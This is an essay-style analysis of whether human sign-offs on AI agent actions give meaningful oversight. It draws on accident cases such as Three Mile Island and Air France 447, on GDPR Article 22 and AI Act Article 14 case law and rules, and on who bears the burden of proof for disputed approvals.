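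Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. No instrument directly showed the operators how much cooling water was in the steam generators. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they wrongly believed there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began but had not shut the reactor down. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

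In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

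Approval software can create the same problem. If a company requires only that its agent show a prompt before it pays, the agent counts as working correctly no matter how little information the prompt contains. Every bad payment that follows will then look like the approver's mistake.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians could detect the fault only through patients' reports of pain, and most of the blame fell on the manufacturer. According to Elish, one reason is that the accidents became public almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the cause. A signed approval probably makes blame more likely to fall on the approver, because investigators have that person's name from the first day.

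Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, and accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society as people can.

A person in a crumple zone may also have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a person, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road, but investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver could have prevented the death and deserved some of the blame, but that does not mean she deserved all of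 it. The director's argument would excuse everybody else only if she did.

The finance manager is in a better position than the pilots, who had about four minutes. She can wait until the next day to sign a payment, unless her company has made that impossible.

### What a named person is good for

Requiring a named person to approve every action can still make sense. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because they can cause harm that no designer or user intended or could have predicted. If an agent makes a wrong payment that nobody had to approve, the accounts department can blame the agent, the agent's maker can blame the settings, and the victim gets no answer. A named approver has a reason to be careful and gives the victim someone to question. Surapani and colleagues likewise want every consequential action by an agent to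 be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

The evidence that accountability makes people more careful is mixed, as the experiments with students and pilots showed. It is also an expensive way to get a telephone call made. In the earlier example, one changed account in 500 was fraudulent, a call to the supplier would reveal 90% of the frauds, and the call cost 15 euros of the manager's time. For the threat of a penalty alone to make the call worth 15 euros to her, the penalty would have to exceed

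15 / (0.002 × 0.9) ≈ 8,300 euros

The company risks losing 48,000 euros, so it already has enough reason to require the call and give her time to make it. If it could pass the loss on to her, it would have less reason to do either.

A victim who wants someone to hold to account also has reason to look mainly to the company, which has more money than the manager and decides how the approvals work. Patients sued Cigna, for example, not the doctors who had signed. It still helps victims to know who signed, because their lawyers can ask the signer what she saw and how long she had.

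*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 opinion post on a European Commission forum, claims that companies now use signers as shields against liability. In its example, a radiologist signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift and becomes liable for reviews that never took place. A thousand readings in eight hours would leave about 29 seconds for each, so it is plausible that difficult scans would not be properly reviewed. The post gives no source for the figure of a thousand.

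Lawyers at another firm caught Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations, so the case doesn't support the post's conclusion that no human review can catch an AI system's confident mistakes. A company can give its own approvers the time and incentive to catch them too.

### Tracing a decision to a person who did not make it

One view, between blaming the signer and excusing her, separates whose decision it was on paper from who used judgement in making it. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, illustrates the difference with a recruiter. An AI system ranks job applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer", as the company's old hiring records define it. The recruiter can override any ranking, and her name is on each decision, but neither she nor anyone else considered whether that definition was right for the job.

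In an established account of meaningful human control, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands it. Walton argues that the recruiter's system can meet both and still leave what he calls an answerability gap. One could trace the decision to plenty of people, but none of them made the judgement they would have to answer for. Defenders of the two conditions can reply that a system built on a bad definition of merit is not responding to the right reasons. Walton answers that somebody still has to decide which reasons are the right ones.

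On a strict reading, very few people would be answerable for their work. Judges apply laws they did not write, and we still expect them to answer for how they apply them. Walton allows that the judgement may belong to someone further up, so responsibility can be divided. The Cigna executives who wrote the list of acceptable diagnoses should answer for the list, and a doctor who signed should answer for saying that a medical review had taken place. In the accounts department, whoever decided that an email is enough to change a supplier's bank details should answer for that rule, and the manager should answer for what she could have noticed while applying it.

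Walton also claims that blame runs "downhill" to the most junior and replaceable person. Walton argues from incentives, without data, and courts do not always assign blame this way. The Delaware judge who fined two lawyers over invented citations spared the local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute. The company lost in the best-known European case about token human review.

### When a human review counts in EU law

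Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. A company might therefore hope to avoid the rule altogether by having a person give final approval.

Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), are meant to prevent this. They state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Under their test, which the Spanish regulator AEPD repeats in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Companies should also record how far a person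 was involved and at what stage. These requirements go considerably further than participation, which is all that *Constitutive vs. Corrective* finds in Article 22 itself. But according to the consultation, nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. As National Law Review explains, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

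The court relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even where bank staff took part, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Looking at the pattern of decisions is a practical test for a court, but like any approval rate, it doesn't show whether a loan officer reviewed a file conscientiously or never opened it. The ruling means that a company selling AI recommendations about people may fall under Article 22 even if a customer's employee signs at the end.

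In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost the drivers their income (WageIndicator, *Uber / Drivers*, 2023). Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, and the lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court, 2023), so the decisions were legally solely automated.

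Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Six months later, a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros for failing to comply with the ruling in the cases of two drivers, plus 4,000 euros for each further day (Faragher, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*, 2023). A company can no longer use a sign-off as a defence once a court treats it as symbolic, and the penalties here fell on Uber, not on the employees who had done the reviewing.

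The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise among the member states appears to drop that change.

Article 22 probably would not apply to the 48,000-euro payment, because paying a supplier is not normally a decision about a person. It would be much more likely to apply if the same agent proposed whom to hire or dismiss.

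### The AI Act and its two-person check

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Skitka's students followed their aid despite a warning that it could be wrong, so awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

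The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces in camera images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove the second check where a false match does the most harm.

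None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will fall under it only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened companies' duty to make sure that staff understand AI, and now requires them to take measures that support this understanding.

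Inspectors still have no settled way to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A company with a log of signatures could tick the checklist item "a person approves each decision". An experiment would plant errors and measure how many the approvers catch.

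*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the same European Commission forum, argues that companies need a record of each AI agent action, including whether it was allowed, blocked or sent to a person, and why. It adds that a log nobody reads would not satisfy Article 14, and that records are evidence of compliance but don't settle whether a company has complied. The post promotes a logging tool, so its author has an interest in detailed logs, but it is right about these limits.

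Remy Wehrung, a reader of the post, objected that the more important question is why the agent was given its permissions in the first place. If an agent can read, export and delete the same data, somebody should have to justify giving it all three. That would also move some responsibility from the person who approves each step to the person who set up the agent.

### Britain and two American states

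Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier to make decisions without human involvement. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The act permits many solely automated decisions, provided the company informs the person affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

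This makes it less tempting to stage a human review, since a company can often automate openly instead. The review then comes after a complaint, when there is a specific objection to examine. An older text by the ICO, the British regulator, quotes European Data Protection Board guidance that the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the complainant has added. A reviewer who knows what the dispute is about is more likely to find the fault than one who approves 300 cases a day, but people who don't complain get no review.

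Some American states have rules for police officers who sign reports drafted by AI. Utah's 2025 law requires the report to disclose the use of AI and the officer to certify that they checked it for accuracy. Under a stricter California law, in force since January 2026, the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, and must also record who used the AI and any recordings the AI worked from.

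If the signed report repeats an error from the California draft that the body camera footage contradicts, a defence lawyer can use the draft to question the officer. An unchanged draft would not prove that the officer never read it, because the draft may have been correct.

| Rule | What a signature log would show | What it would leave open | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An employee took part | Whether she could change the decision and considered the data | No |
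| AI Act, Article 14 | A person approved the output | Whether the system let her understand and override it | No |
| AI Act, two-person check | Two people confirmed the match | Whether each checked separately and had the training | No |
| UK act of 2025 | A person took part | Whether her part was meaningful | No |
| Utah, police reports | The officer certified the report, if the signed text includes this | Whether the officer really checked it | Probably, with the AI disclosure |
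| California, police reports | The officer confirmed the review and the facts | What the AI had drafted, and from which recordings | No |

A detailed log can also damage the company that keeps it. If the timestamps show that the second person confirmed a face match two seconds after the first, the company will struggle to argue that she verified it separately.

### Who has to prove that the signature is genuine

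If a signer denies approving an action, someone has to prove whether she did. The term "non-repudiation" suggests that the signature already proves her approval. Lawyers and computer scientists argued about this around 2000, when online banking was spreading.

The party relying on a paper signature generally has to prove that it is genuine. Under Britain's Bills of Exchange Act of 1882, a forged signature normally has no effect, so a bank that pays a forged cheque usually bears the loss. In 2000, Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli argued that the technical idea of non-repudiation reverses the burden of proof. If a valid digital signature counts as undeniable, the supposed signer has to prove that she did not make it. That may be impossible if malware used her key and then deleted itself. In the same year, Nicholas Bohm, Ian Brown and Brian Gladman objected that banks were using their online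 terms to make customers bear a risk that the banks bore for cheques.

Banks also have a case for holding customers liable. A bank cannot see who is sitting at a customer's computer, and customers who could disown any payment would have little reason to protect their passwords. This justifies making careless customers pay, but not customers whose bank chose an insecure system.

When someone disputes a signed approval, a law or a contract decides which side has to prove its case. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. The bank's record that the customer's card or app was used is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. Business customers can agree to waive this protection, so the finance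 manager's company should check its contract. German procedural law, by contrast, presumes that an electronic signature of the most secure class is genuine unless facts raise serious doubt.

The British Post Office cases show what can happen when courts trust a computer's records too readily. From 1999, the Post Office's Horizon software often reported that local branches were short of money when they were not. Branch managers had to sign off Horizon's accounts, and those who signed figures that looked wrong to them risked a charge of false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, but the Post Office and its supplier held the evidence of Horizon's faults. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions.

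Like the Post Office, an employer has most of the evidence when a manager denies having given an approval. It chose the phones, registered the keys and stores the agent's logs. It would be fairer to expect the employer to show who could unlock the manager's phone and what the screen displayed than to expect her to prove that her deputy used it.

In the running example, the manager did approve the payment, so the bank can prove its case, and the loss will normally stay with the company unless it recovers the money from the fraudster. The company and the manager are left to dispute whether she had a fair chance to stop the payment. To settle that, they would need a copy of the screen she saw, the number of other requests waiting that afternoon, and a record of what happened the last time somebody refused.
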